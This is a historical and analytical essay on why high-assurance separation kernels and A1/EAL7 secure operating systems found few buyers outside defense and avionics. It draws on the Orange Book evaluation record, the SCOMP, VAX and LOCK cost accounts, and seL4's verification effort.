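# Why high-assurance separation products stayed confined to defense and avionics

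## What high-assurance separation products are

High-assurance separation products are operating-system kernels, and machines built around them, that stop programs on a shared computer from passing data to one another except along routes the owner has approved. Ordinary operating systems try to do much the same, but these products come with evidence that the separation works, which security engineers call assurance. That evidence includes a design small enough for outsiders to examine completely, and sometimes a mathematical proof. Work on these products began in US military computing in the early 1970s, and most customers since then have been armed forces, intelligence agencies and aircraft makers.

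### One machine, several clearances

The original problem was partly cost. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) told the US Air Force that its commands wanted to put people with different clearances on one time-shared computer, but that no system on the market protected classified data well enough. The alternatives were to run separate computers for separate applications or to clear every user for the most sensitive file on the machine. Anderson's panel guessed that secure sharing might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified computers by 20 to 40 percent.

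The panel worried most about the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes a program to take over the operating system. Locks, guards and encrypted lines don't stop this person, who already has access. Every known attempt by "tiger teams" to break into the systems of the day had succeeded. Anderson added that a failed attempt would have proved little, since the team might have missed the flaw. If testing can't establish security, confidence has to come from how people build the system. Commercial designers had little reason to build that way because, according to Anderson, they dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic for the business customers who made up most of their market.

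Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to read, write or run something against a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three demands:

- It must be tamperproof, or an attacker will just rewrite it.
- Every access must go through it. If some programs skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
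- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Honeywell's 635 computer, with its GCOS III operating system, shows how a normal product fails. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own memory. But programs called the operating system to read a disk or print a page, and the operating system mostly ran with that check switched off, so some accesses went unchecked. Treating the whole of GCOS III as the reference monitor would not solve the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to analyse completely.

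The same idea underlies the term "trusted computing base" (TCB), from the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (Department of Defense, 1985), known as the Orange Book. The TCB is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. A program outside the TCB can be buggy or hostile without breaking the policy. When a vendor adds security to a finished operating system, the TCB spreads over much of that system, and the Department of Defense warned that confidence drops as the TCB's code grows.

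### Rushby's separation kernel

Early secure systems used one kernel both to keep programs apart and to enforce the military's classification rules. Those rules are a form of mandatory access control, meaning that users and programs cannot override them. A program may read data at or below its own level and write data at or above it, so secret data does not move to a lower level.

Rushby (1981) pointed out in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* that even printing breaks this scheme. The program that manages the print queue has to run at the highest level to read everybody's files, but it then cannot delete an unclassified file after printing it, because deleting counts as writing to a lower level. Designers got around this by exempting the program and calling it a "trusted process". Each exempted program became part of the TCB, although nobody had precisely defined its correct behaviour.

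Rushby's worst example was the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. A human officer had to approve anything sent to the less classified system. The Guard's builders used a kernel that let information flow only toward the more classified system, so they needed trusted processes to bypass that restriction. Verifying those processes took far more resources than planned.

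Rushby instead proposed designing the system as if every component had its own computer in its own box, with wires only between components that need to communicate. Security then depends on the wiring and on the few boxes that do something critical, such as encryption. To save hardware, all the components run on one processor under a separation kernel, which makes the shared machine indistinguishable from the separate boxes when viewed from inside any component. The compartments the kernel creates are now called partitions. The kernel contains no classification rules, so the critical components implement whatever policy the system needs.

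The vendor then has to prove that no channels exist except the configured ones. Proving that there are no channels at all is easier, so Rushby reduced the first problem to the second. Two partitions communicate through a shared object X, which one writes and the other reads. His method replaces X with X1 in the sender and X2 in the receiver, which amounts to cutting the wire. If the partitions are now completely isolated, X was the only channel between them. Rushby granted that this might look specious, since the proof is about a slightly different system from the one in use. The defence is that the change only renames an object, so its effects are fully understood.

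Isolation has an exact meaning too. Call the two partitions red and black. Let $s$ be the state of the real machine, $R(s)$ the part of it that red can observe and $B(s)$ the part that black can observe. Whenever the machine carries out an operation $op$ for red, two equations must hold:

$$R(op(s)) = op_R(R(s)) \qquad\qquad B(op(s)) = B(s)$$

The first means that red gets exactly the result it would have got from $op_R$, the corresponding operation on a private machine. The second means that the operation changes nothing black can observe. Four more conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation. One, for instance, forbids black's devices from changing anything red can observe. The conditions cover the contents of the machine's state but not how long an operation takes, so a program that signals by running fast or slow needs separate treatment.

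Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had already built a working example, a kernel for the PDP-11/34 minicomputer called the Secure User Environment. It took up about 5,000 words of memory, including data. The designers kept it small by fixing the number of partitions and omitting a scheduler, so each partition kept the processor until it yielded it. They also banned direct memory access, the usual way for fast devices to move data, because it bypasses the memory protection, and they made up for the lost speed with special-purpose hardware.

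### MILS and a small example

For some years separation kernels mainly served encryption devices. *The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing* (Boettcher, DeLong et al., 2008) reports that by the late 1990s, better hardware and kernels could switch between partitions tens or hundreds of thousands of times a second, which made larger systems practical. Mark Vanfleet presented the resulting design, called MILS (multiple independent levels of security), at an Open Group security forum in 2002 (Parkinson, 2016).

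*Separation and Integration in MILS* (Rushby, 2008) divides MILS design into two strictly separate steps. The designer first draws the components and the permitted flows between them, making the trusted components as few and as simple as possible. The designer then decides which components will share hardware, and a separation kernel makes the sharing safe.

Suppose a naval office holds Secret ship positions and wants to release rough, unclassified ones to a civilian port. One computer is divided into three partitions. The Secret partition runs an ordinary operating system and a database, and the unclassified partition runs an ordinary operating system with e-mail. The third partition runs a filter, a small program with almost no supporting software beneath it. The configuration allows two flows, from Secret to the filter and from the filter to unclassified. Nothing else can pass between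 partitions, because this kind of kernel blocks all flows by default and the system's integrator has to allow each one explicitly (Furgel and Saftig, 2016, *Common Criteria Protection Profile Multiple Independent Levels of Security*). The filter deletes the fields that must stay secret, rounds the coordinates and rejects any message containing a forbidden keyword.

If malware takes over the Secret partition, it can send anything to the filter but has no other way out. The TCB no longer includes either of the large operating systems, only the hardware, the kernel with its configuration, and the filter.

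Some risk remains, because malware could hide a few bits in the rounded coordinates, and a good filter slows that leak but doesn't stop it entirely. The kernel also enforces whatever the configuration contains, so if an integrator mistakenly adds a direct flow from Secret to unclassified, the kernel will allow it. Upward flow can also leak information, as Rushby explains. If an unclassified sensor sends data to a Secret partition faster than the partition can read it, the partition needs some way to signal "wait", and that signal is itself a flow from Secret to unclassified.

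Boettcher and colleagues list the F-35 fighter, the Zumwalt-class destroyer and the Army's Future Combat Systems as US military programmes with MILS-like designs proposed or under development. They also hoped for an open market in which vendors would sell kernels, filters and other parts off the shelf. However, buyers could learn little from the MILS label alone. *MILS Architecture*, from the European research project EURO-MILS, observed that products labelled MILS had been around since the mid-2000s, but no standard defined what a MILS system had to contain.

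### Assurance and features

Two operating systems with the same access rules can seem identical to users even if one vendor has done much more to verify its system's security. Both systems refuse a user with a Secret clearance who asks for a Top Secret file, and their labels, logins and audit records work alike. Both vendors supply a formal model of the security policy. The first vendor describes the TCB's interface in prose, argues informally that the code matches the description, and tests the result. The second also writes the interface in a formal specification language, shows that this specification agrees with the policy model (by formal techniques wherever tools exist), maps it to the source code, and uses formal methods to search for covert channels, which leak data through mechanisms not intended for communication.

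In Orange Book terms the first system is class B3 and the second class A1. The Department of Defense calls the two classes "functionally equivalent", and what the A1 customer pays extra for is evidence. Even that evidence has a limit, because A1 requires verification of the design and accepts an informal argument that the code follows it. (The developers of seL4, a much later kernel, carried the proof down to the code.)

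The Orange Book first came out in August 1983, according to the National Computer Security Center, which evaluated products against it. The Common Criteria, an international standard that grades products by evaluation assurance level (EAL), later replaced the Orange Book.

| Orange Book class | What it requires | Common Criteria level | Official name |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing: the product failed to reach a higher class | EAL1 | Functionally tested |
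| C1 | Users can restrict access to their own data | EAL2 | Structurally tested |
| C2 | Individual accountability through logins and audit | EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control | EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed |
| B2 | Formal policy model, structured TCB, covert channel search | EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested |
| B3 | TCB minimised to meet the three reference monitor demands | EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested |
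| A1 | Same features as B3, with a formally specified and verified design | EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested |

The rows match only by rank. An Orange Book class combines features with evidence, whereas an EAL measures evidence alone, so "EAL7" indicates only how deeply evaluators examined a product. A buyer who wants to know what the product protects has to read its security target or a protection profile, which sets requirements for a whole class of products. The US National Security Agency issued a protection profile for separation kernels in 2007. A plus sign, as in EAL6+, means the evaluation added requirements beyond the standard package for that level.

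Common Criteria (2022) describes the EAL scale as balancing the level of assurance against the cost and feasibility of obtaining it. A formal model of the security policy is required only from EAL6 upward. The final draft of the next edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), keeps all seven levels. Separation kernels are usually intended for the upper levels. Aviation Today's *MILS Operating Systems Safety and Security* (2006) gave EAL6+ and EAL7 as the goal of the US Air Force's MILS project, while Furgel and Saftig's European profile sets a lower minimum of augmented EAL5.

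Evaluation examines a product on its own, apart from any particular site. Accreditation is a separate decision in which an official approves one installed system for use with real data. The Orange Book states that evaluation does not count as accreditation, so a high grade alone does not authorise anyone to use the product.

Aviation has its own guidance, DO-178, which regulators accept for airborne software. It calls for more evidence the worse a software failure would be for the aircraft. DO-178 covers accidental errors, whereas security evaluators assume an attacker who searches for the one flaw that testing missed and who may have written one of the programs on board. The kernels have much in common, since avionics makers also use partitions to run several functions on one processor, mainly to keep a fault in one from spreading to the rest.

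### What "confined" means

The claim that these products stayed confined to defense and avionics means that separation products sold on high-assurance evidence (an A1 rating, an EAL6 or EAL7 certificate, or a machine-checked proof) found few customers outside those two fields. Kernels certified at EAL5 are borderline cases.

Isolation is widely used in commercial computing. Rushby noted in 1981 that a separation kernel closely resembles a virtual machine monitor such as IBM's VM/370, and commercial data centres now use virtual machines to keep customers apart. A cloud company that relies on them is a counterexample to the claim that high-assurance products stayed confined to defense and avionics only if it chose its software for this kind of evidence. A bank that bought an A1 system because of the rating would be a counterexample, and enough such banks would refute the claim.

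## Orange Book A1 systems and the lack of buyers

The most direct explanation for why high-assurance products stayed confined to defense and avionics is that few customers wanted them. The Orange Book is the best test of this, because the US government wrote it partly to create a commercial market for such products. Vendors had a public standard and free evaluations, and several large vendors took part. Between 1984 and 1998, only four evaluations ended in an A1 rating.

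### The plan

For most of the 1970s, the Pentagon paid government contractors to build secure systems. Steve Walker, who moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978, replaced that approach with one in which computer companies would build security into their ordinary products and a government center would grade the results. Lipner could not establish what prompted the change, but he reports in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that vendors disliked it less than the prospect of building to government specifications.

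The center opened at the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981. Its deputy director was Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who had commissioned Anderson's study. Products that passed went on an Evaluated Products List, which vendors could cite in advertisements and government buyers could cite in purchase specifications. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that Schell insisted on a short series of strictly ordered classes. Schell's reason was that procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but have no training in comparing security designs. An officer would look up the class that an application needed and buy something at or above it. (Schaefer joined the center as chief scientist in 1982 and helped write the Orange Book, so he is partly describing his own work.)

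The center's staff expected vendors to start at C2, which many could reach by modifying an operating system they already sold, and then move up to B1. They called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels" because vendors would practise on it before building the B2, B3 and A1 systems that the military needed so that users with different clearances could share one machine. Schaefer says the drafters also wanted the lowest class in each division to be within reach of a product that already held the highest class in the division below.

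The center's staff believed mandatory controls were the right answer for secure systems, and they expected vendors to rush to build them and customers to buy them. Lipner calls this demand "presumed". The examples in the first public draft, from May 1982, were an early sign of a problem. The draft named example systems for almost every class. Those for C2 were commercial add-ons for IBM mainframes, while every A1 example came from a government-funded project.

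### The evaluation counts

Lipner gives the number of completed evaluations for each year from 1984 to 1998. They add up to 76:

| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 20 | 56 | 76 |

Sixty of the 76 entries were at C2 or B1, the two classes that the center had regarded as preparation. The figures also overstate the number of products, since some vendors had several versions of one system evaluated, and a few entries are databases or network components.

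By 1990, seven years after the Orange Book was published, only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above: Multics, a time-sharing system developed at MIT and sold by Honeywell, and Honeywell's SCOMP. Twelve of the fifteen evaluations at B2 and above finished after that, but according to Lipner, vendors had by then stopped starting projects at those levels. The later ratings came from new versions of systems like SCOMP and, presumably, from projects already under way, so the number of evaluations completed in a year is a poor measure of demand that year.

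### Systems that reached A1

SCOMP (Secure Communications Processor) began as a secure front end to connect terminals to a Multics mainframe. The Air Force's plan to rebuild Multics around a security kernel collapsed in 1976, and Honeywell's government contracting division then turned SCOMP into a standalone computer, with a kernel and an operating system similar to Unix. The kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, and trusted programs outside it had about another 10,000. By 1985 SCOMP was the first system with an A1 rating.

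Honeywell's SCOMP sold badly. C. Bonneau, whom MacKenzie and Pottinger interviewed for *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), put sales of the original version at "under 30" and said that it never broke even. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would expand the market by 5 percent at best compared with B3, so the company dropped the formal verification work and aimed for B3.

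Since A1 adds only evidence to B3's requirements, Honeywell was in effect estimating how many more customers formal verification alone would bring. The estimate was only an internal forecast for an already tiny market, which Bonneau recalled in a 1993 interview, but Honeywell believed it enough to act on it. A descendant of SCOMP was still on sale in 2014, and Lipner describes it as the only survivor of the Orange Book's high-assurance systems.

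GEMSOS was a security kernel from Gemini Computers, the small company where Schell worked after leaving the government. Its A1 rating was for what evaluators called an "M-component", the part of a network that enforces mandatory access control, so other companies could build it into larger systems. Boeing's MLS LAN was a local network that computers handling different classifications could share. Blacker, a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network, also received an A1 rating, in 1991. These products were narrower than the general-purpose operating systems that the center had hoped would earn its top rating.

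### The VAX security kernel

The most serious commercial attempt at A1 came from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a major computer maker whose main product line was the VAX. DEC wanted an A1 system that could run its customers' existing software, so it built the kernel as a virtual machine monitor (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012, *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*). Each virtual machine behaved like a separate VAX and could run an ordinary DEC operating system, while the kernel kept the machines apart and enforced the classification rules between them. This was the closest of the large vendors' A1 projects to a modern separation product.

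DEC conceived the project in 1981, and a study the next year found it feasible. A research prototype was running by 1984. Full testing at customers' sites did not begin until late 1989, by which time the kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements. The development team called the field test highly successful and considered the kernel "capable of receiving an A1 rating", but it never finished the formal top-level specification that A1 requires, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines.

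In 1990 DEC cancelled the product. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, who later wrote the history of the Orange Book, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that cancelling was "a better business decision" than shipping an unprofitable product. The VAX models that the kernel ran on were by then slow and expensive compared with DEC's newest ones. DEC had left out support for Ethernet, the standard office network, to save development time, and potential users complained. The kernel was also designed for time-sharing, while customers were moving to individual workstations. DEC had plans to fix all of these problems but doubted that sales would ever repay the cost.

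Some of the engineers disagreed. Paul Karger and four colleagues on the project published a retrospective in 1991, and MacKenzie and Pottinger cite it for the view that there were enough potential users.

Both accounts can be true. Engineers at a field test meet people who would like to have the product, whereas a manager has to ask how many of them will pay, at what price, and how much more the company must spend before it can deliver. By 1990 DEC could not recover what it had spent on the kernel, so the only development costs that mattered were those of moving to newer hardware, adding Ethernet, adapting the design to workstations and completing the evaluation. If, to use invented figures, this work cost $10 million and each sale brought in $100,000 after its own costs, DEC would need 100 sales to break even, more than three times what the original SCOMP achieved. The engineers would see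 50 enthusiastic customers as a healthy market, but Lipner would expect DEC to lose $5 million even if all of them bought the product.

The engineers' retrospective describes US export controls on B3 and A1 operating systems as "extremely onerous" and likely to interfere with many sales, even to close NATO allies. Some of the interested customers might therefore have been unable to buy. Others wanted Ethernet support, which DEC had not built.

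MacKenzie and Pottinger give no count of likely orders, so readers cannot check Lipner's arithmetic. He also has a stake in the argument, since a general lack of demand would justify his decision. But DEC had no obvious reason to cancel a finished kernel that it expected to make money.

### Customers without clearances

In his history, Lipner applies the same reasoning to the Orange Book as a whole. He argues that government purchases were too small to change how vendors built their products, and that neither commercial nor government customers valued what the Orange Book required vendors to add, above all mandatory access control.

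Other sources support the claim about market size. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, which looks back on an NSA workstation project, says the government market was far too small to have real influence with successful commercial vendors. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, an overview from 2005, says high development costs and a small user community together kept multilevel security out of commercial products. IBM's behavior is also consistent with the claim. In the mid-1980s, IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system for personal computers, then gave it to Trusted Information Systems, a consulting company Walker had founded, instead of continuing to market it.

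Banks had serious security concerns, but MacKenzie and Pottinger explain that banks worried most about unauthorised changes to data, whereas the military worried most about disclosure. A rule that stops Secret data from reaching an unclassified file does little to stop a clerk from altering an account balance. Banks also had no elaborate system of clearances and classifications for the software to enforce. Businesses and civilian agencies expected less capable attackers than the military did, and wanted roughly the features of the C classes.

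Lipner's claim is weaker for government customers. An Air Force computing center in the Pentagon needed programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would run on Top Secret data, and informal reports suggest that mandatory controls were useful there, although a system built on the same rules was almost unusable in a Navy trial with classified e-mail. Some government customers did need what the Orange Book offered, but there may not have been enough of them.

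Even where Lipner is right, his argument is mostly about one feature, classification labels, which the Orange Book tied to assurance. A company with no use for the labels might still have paid for strong evidence that one program could not read another's data. The Orange Book had no class for a product that offered such evidence without the labels. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, European critics considered this a serious flaw because it ruled out systems with simple functions and high assurance. Walker defended tying features to assurance because it gave an ordinary programme manager a simple rating to work with.

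Virtual machine monitors had this problem. The System Development Corporation built KVM/370, a secure version of IBM's VM/370, and the 1982 draft named it as an example of an A1 system. Schaefer says that KVM/370 and another monitor aiming for A1 met the requirements for architecture and formal verification but would have failed some of the requirements for C1 and C2, so both would have received a D under the Orange Book's rules. C1 and C2 require a system to control and record what each individual user does. A kernel that only separates virtual machines cannot do this for several users inside the same one. The evaluation team wanted to require one human user per virtual machine. A separation kernel of Rushby's kind, which leaves such policies to other components, would presumably have had the same problem.

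The poor sales of A1 systems are good evidence that businesses did not want military labels, but much weaker evidence that they would have refused high-assurance separation without the labels, because hardly anyone tried to sell them such a product. Honeywell's 5 percent estimate isolates the value of formal verification, but only among customers already considering a B3 system.

### Evaluators and vendors

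Schaefer puts much of the blame on the evaluation process, and therefore on his own organisation. He concludes that the process "ended up killing off vendor participation" because vendors could not predict how long a rating would take or what it would cost.

The first problem was the Orange Book's wording. The people who wrote it had worked together for years and thought its terms were clear, but when evaluators asked them what particular phrases meant, their answers often differed. C2, for instance, requires access controls on "named objects", such as files. Evaluators and vendors had to decide whether a message channel between two running programs is also a named object. If it is, the vendor has to add access controls and audit records for those channels, possibly to a finished product.

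The center answered such questions through a process called criteria interpretation. Staff drafted an answer, circulated it for comments, revised it and published it, which took weeks to years. Until then, the evaluation team could not safely tell the vendor which design to choose, and a wrong choice was extremely expensive to reverse. Each interpretation set a precedent for later evaluations and, according to Schaefer, always seemed to add a requirement. People called this "criteria creep", and it affected vendors already under evaluation.

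Lipner writes that the Orange Book requires little design documentation at C2 and B1, but that evaluators were demanding it anyway by the mid-1980s. Vendors hired staff or contractors to write documents for the evaluators that didn't help the developers. A 1988 entry on the center's online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

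The 1982 draft named IBM's RACF, an add-on that controls access to mainframe data, as an example of C2, but in 1984 RACF received only a C1. Two insiders remember different reasons, though in both accounts IBM put speed ahead of a security control. Lipner recalls that the discussion at the time centred on RACF's failure to ensure that new files contained no leftover data from deleted ones, a safeguard that IBM's engineers thought would slow the system too much. Schaefer instead attributes the rating to IBM letting customers switch off auditing to improve performance.

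At the higher classes, delays could be fatal. Schaefer says that some vendors abandoned projects because the hardware had become obsolete during the evaluation. In at least two cases, one at A1 and one at B2, he pressed the center's senior managers to break a stalemate and decide. The evaluators had little guidance on when they had done enough, and the vendors needed revenue to keep their teams together. (The center later created a scheme for keeping ratings current as products changed, but at first only for the lower classes.)

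Schaefer names none of the projects that vendors abandoned, so his account doesn't show how many would have found customers. But his testimony is more credible because he is criticising a process he helped run, and because Lipner, who draws a different conclusion, reports many of the same problems.

### Requirements that nobody enforced

Defenders of the A1 approach, such as Schell, blame the government, which they say asked industry for high-assurance systems and then failed to buy them. Bonneau's account of selling SCOMP fits this view. He said that requests for proposals would imply strong security requirements, which agencies then waived or weakened.

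MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Building and evaluating a demonstrably secure system took so long that it was expensive and out of date when it reached the market. Buyers were tempted to choose cheaper, newer, less secure products. Sales stayed low, which raised the cost per unit and made the next buyer even less likely to choose the secure system.

Procurement rules made this worse. Schaefer describes an Air Force attempt to require a B2 operating system or an equivalent. Multics was essentially the only product that could comply in time, so the procurement officer ruled the requirement anticompetitive and disallowed it. The center had designed its simple classes for such officers. If other officers reasoned the same way, the first vendor to reach a high class could not benefit from a requirement for that class until a competitor also reached it, and the competitor had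 little reason to invest before the requirement existed.

Other buyers asked for a higher class than they needed. Schaefer recalls many procurements and development contracts that specified A1, and at least one that asked for A2 so that the system would not become obsolete. A2 had appeared in drafts as a class with verified code, but the final Orange Book did not include it. Many of these systems were for closed sites where almost every user had clearance for nearly everything on the machine, and B1 would have been enough. The customers wanted the best system they could buy, and the center's staff ended up recommending lower classes.

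If an agency specified A1 for a system that needed only B1, it may have been sensible to waive the requirement once it saw the price, which complicates the charge that the government broke its promise. In such cases, the requests for proposals would have overstated the need, and vendors who relied on them would have overestimated the market. Even at the center, Schaefer and his colleagues could not persuade the director or most of the office chiefs to use any commercial product from the center's own list, including the Multics system that it ran for its evaluators.

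### Evidence that would separate the explanations

All of these explanations predict few A1 sales, so evaluation counts alone cannot distinguish between them. SCOMP offers a useful test because it was rated early. It received its A1 rating within about two years of the Orange Book's publication and for several years had no A1 competitor among general-purpose operating systems. If slow evaluation had been the main obstacle, SCOMP should have sold well, but its original version sold fewer than 30 units. Slow evaluation therefore cannot be the whole explanation. SCOMP's poor sales are consistent with the procurement problem, since an officer might reject a lone product as anticompetitive.

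The VAX kernel is also evidence that evaluators' delays were not the main cause. Eight years passed between its conception and its full field test, and Lipner attributed its cancellation to DEC's own hardware, missing features and the market. Faster interpretations from evaluators might have helped somewhat, but would not have added Ethernet support or brought back customers who had moved to workstations.

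The published accounts don't record how many solicitations required B2 or above, how many of those systems had to serve users with different clearances, or how often agencies dropped the requirement before signing a contract. Those figures would have to come from the purchasing files, and they are needed to distinguish weak government demand from bad purchasing. If agencies often waived the requirement for systems that needed the protection, that would support the defenders of A1. If few systems needed it, Lipner would be right about government customers too. The accounts do include testimony from both the buying and selling sides, by Schaefer and Bonneau, that agencies wrote high requirements into their requests.

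Lipner's explanation largely accounts for the lack of commercial buyers. Banks had no clearances to enforce, and faster evaluation would not have changed that. Within government, the causes probably reinforced each other, with delays and unenforced requirements shrinking an already small market. A firm commitment to buy might have sustained a few more A1 systems, but they would still have been defense products.

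### "C2 by '92"

In the late 1980s the center stopped waiting for vendors to reach the higher classes and made C2, its entry-level class, the goal, with the new slogan "C2 by '92". A national policy issued in 1987 required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems.

C2 does not require mandatory access control, so a program can normally do whatever the user running it can do. If a user with a Secret clearance runs a program with malicious code hidden in it, the code can copy Secret files to a place where uncleared users can read them, and a C2 system handles the copying as if the user had chosen to do it.

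Lipner thinks the new policy achieved its aims. Most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, and it became hard for an agency to buy a commercial operating system without that rating. The results came late, though, with only 30 evaluations completed at all classes by the end of 1992 and 28 more in 1994 and 1995 alone. The policy's success suggests that vendors will respond to a government requirement when they can meet it by modifying a product they already sell to everyone. An A1 requirement would have meant building a separate product for a small group of customers, so the success of C2 is little evidence of whether the same pressure could have worked for A1.

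A C2 rating could also cover less than buyers might assume. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that in 1996, as Windows NT was spreading through the defense sector, its C2 rating applied only to stand-alone machines with their floppy drives disabled. Tech Trend Notes (2000), an NSA research publication, reported that the shift to commercial products had "seriously eroded our ability to protect information" belonging to the national security community.

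## What assurance costs

Whether 30 sales are too few depends on what the product costs. People often quote a single figure for the cost of assurance, but a vendor faces four separate costs:

- building the kernel, which costs money with or without assurance
- producing the evidence, such as formal specifications, proofs and covert channel analysis
- getting through evaluation, including the staff time spent answering evaluators and rewriting documents for them
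- adapting applications, so that customers have something to run

A vendor who finds a cheaper way to write proofs saves on the evidence and still has to pay for the rest.

### The LOCK ledger

LOCK (Logical Coprocessing Kernel) is the best-documented case. The National Computer Security Center started the programme in 1987 to build a general-purpose system that met or exceeded the A1 requirements. Honeywell won the contract, and in 1989 it spun the team off as Secure Computing Corporation. Defense contract rules made both companies log their hours against more than 300 separate tasks, and government auditors checked the records. Smith (2001), in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, sorted those hours into categories. (He worked for Secure Computing, but his verdict on formal methods is too mixed to read like a sales pitch.)

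LOCK's TCB had about 116,000 lines of code, nearly all of it in C. A separate coprocessor made the access decisions, and a built-in encryption unit protected the disks. Customers' programs ran on LOCK/ix, a version of Unix outside the TCB.

| Activity | Labour hours | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| System engineering | 28,848 | Building |
| TCB software | 64,448 | Building |
| Formal assurance of the TCB | 37,581 | Evidence |
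| LOCK/ix | 18,250 | Adapting applications |
| Encryption software | 19,490 | Building |
| Cryptographic assurance | 6,582 | Evidence |
| Integration and testing | 36,192 | Building |
| Total | 211,391 | |

Formal assurance added 58 percent to the hours spent on trusted computing base (TCB) software. High assurance added only 26 percent to the programme as a whole, even though that figure also counts the cryptographic work, because the much larger base includes system engineering, testing and the Unix layer. The 58 percent figure is the better guide for a vendor who has a kernel and wants A1 evidence for it, while the 26 percent figure is better for a customer paying for a complete system.

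Smith thinks the 58 percent may be somewhat high, because some of the engineering and testing hours belonged to the TCB. But it leaves out what a completed A1 evaluation would have cost. The development programme cost about $23 million between 1987 and 1992. If an hour of assurance work cost about as much as any other hour, the evidence accounted for $4 million to $5 million of that.

Proofs took up surprisingly little of the formal assurance time. Writing the specifications took 21,635 hours and comparing them with the source code took 9,217, while proving that the design matched the policy took 6,729, including covert channel analysis and support for the proof tools. However, 61 percent of the formal text consisted of lemmas, intermediate results that the proof software needed but human readers did not. The software was so slow that one mathematician used three computers to check three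 proofs at once, and there were doubts about whether its results were sound. All this work verified only the design of the TCB's interface. The team also tried to specify the code formally, but the specifications became too complex for the software.

The Unix layer took about half as many hours as formal assurance. It let customers run ordinary Unix programs from text terminals, with no graphics or windows. By 1991 military offices were buying networked PCs, and Smith calls LOCK "a solution looking for a problem".

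### Why LOCK skipped its A1 evaluation

The ledger has no row for evaluation because LOCK never completed an evaluation. Secure Computing had done most of what A1 requires, and consultants chosen by the government had reviewed its proofs. The main technical gap was that the team had mapped the specification to code only for LOCK's data structures and two of the TCB's services.

Evaluations were free, but Secure Computing could not predict how much of its staff's time one would take. Smith explains that the evaluators assigned to LOCK might have demanded costly revisions to the documents or rejected design decisions that other government reviewers had already seen. The company was new and struggling, and it could not take that risk.

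LOCK's developer gave the assurance documents directly to customers instead of obtaining a security rating. Military sites and the Defense Information Systems Agency used them, along with extensive third-party testing, to accredit systems built on LOCK. This worked because the customers had experts who could understand a formal specification. A commercial buyer would presumably have needed the rating.

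### What the formal work found

Smith reports that formal methods found 68 percent of the flaws detected in LOCK's multilevel security mechanisms. Writing the formal specifications found 25 percent, the proofs another 25 percent, and comparing specifications with code 18 percent. Integration and testing found only 11 percent, despite taking more hours than any of the formal activities.

These figures overstate how effective the formal work was. The team spent its testing hours getting the whole system to run, and LOCK's security tests were limited because the research programme gave priority to formal assurance. The team later wrote systematic tests of access between security levels, which exposed numerous flaws in the same mechanisms. Formal methods therefore found 68 percent of the flaws discovered at the time, but presumably a smaller share of all the flaws that existed.

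The later tests were for the Standard Mail Guard, a product that Secure Computing built from LOCK for about $9 million over two years. It passed e-mail between Secret and unclassified networks, and its first installation was in 1994. During one 90-day period, the developers, testers and formal assurance team together found about 205 flaws. The formal team found 39 of them, or 19 percent, with between a third and a half of the testers' effort. Smith's summary says that only 14 percent of all the flaws were of a type that formal assurance could detect. (His table gives 24 flaws in multilevel security, which is closer to 12 percent.)

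The share is low because the formal model described only the security policy. A crash or a slow response doesn't violate a rule about Secret data, so proving that the system follows the rule doesn't show that it is reliable or fast. LOCK was too unreliable for serious use when the formal work was complete, and about half of the effort on the guard went into reliability and performance.

Smith concludes that formal assurance is worth paying for when the modeled properties cover most of what the system has to do. By that standard, a separation kernel is a better candidate than LOCK was, since keeping partitions apart is nearly its whole job. Secure Computing reused the guard's architecture in Sidewinder, a commercial firewall announced in late 1994. Sidewinder took LOCK's ideas outside defense, but Smith mentions no proofs or rating for it.

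### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, a small kernel that leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. A team in Sydney finished its first correctness proof in 2009. The team wrote an abstract specification of the kernel's behaviour, a more detailed executable version, and the C code. It then proved, in two steps, that everything the C code can do is something the abstract specification allows. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe later proofs that carry this result down to the compiled program and show that seL4 can serve as a separation kernel. The security proofs took much less effort than the first proof, because they could work from the abstract specification.

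The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and its proof covered 7,500 of them, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools, and the group thought it could repeat the work in under 10. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the proof alone at about 20 person-years.

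LOCK's formal assurance took about 21 person-years, at 1,800 hours a year, which is nearly the same amount of labour as seL4's proof. The seL4 team proved the code itself, while LOCK's team worked on the interface design of a trusted computing base 13 times as long. The labour works out at roughly 20 minutes per line of code for LOCK and four hours for seL4.

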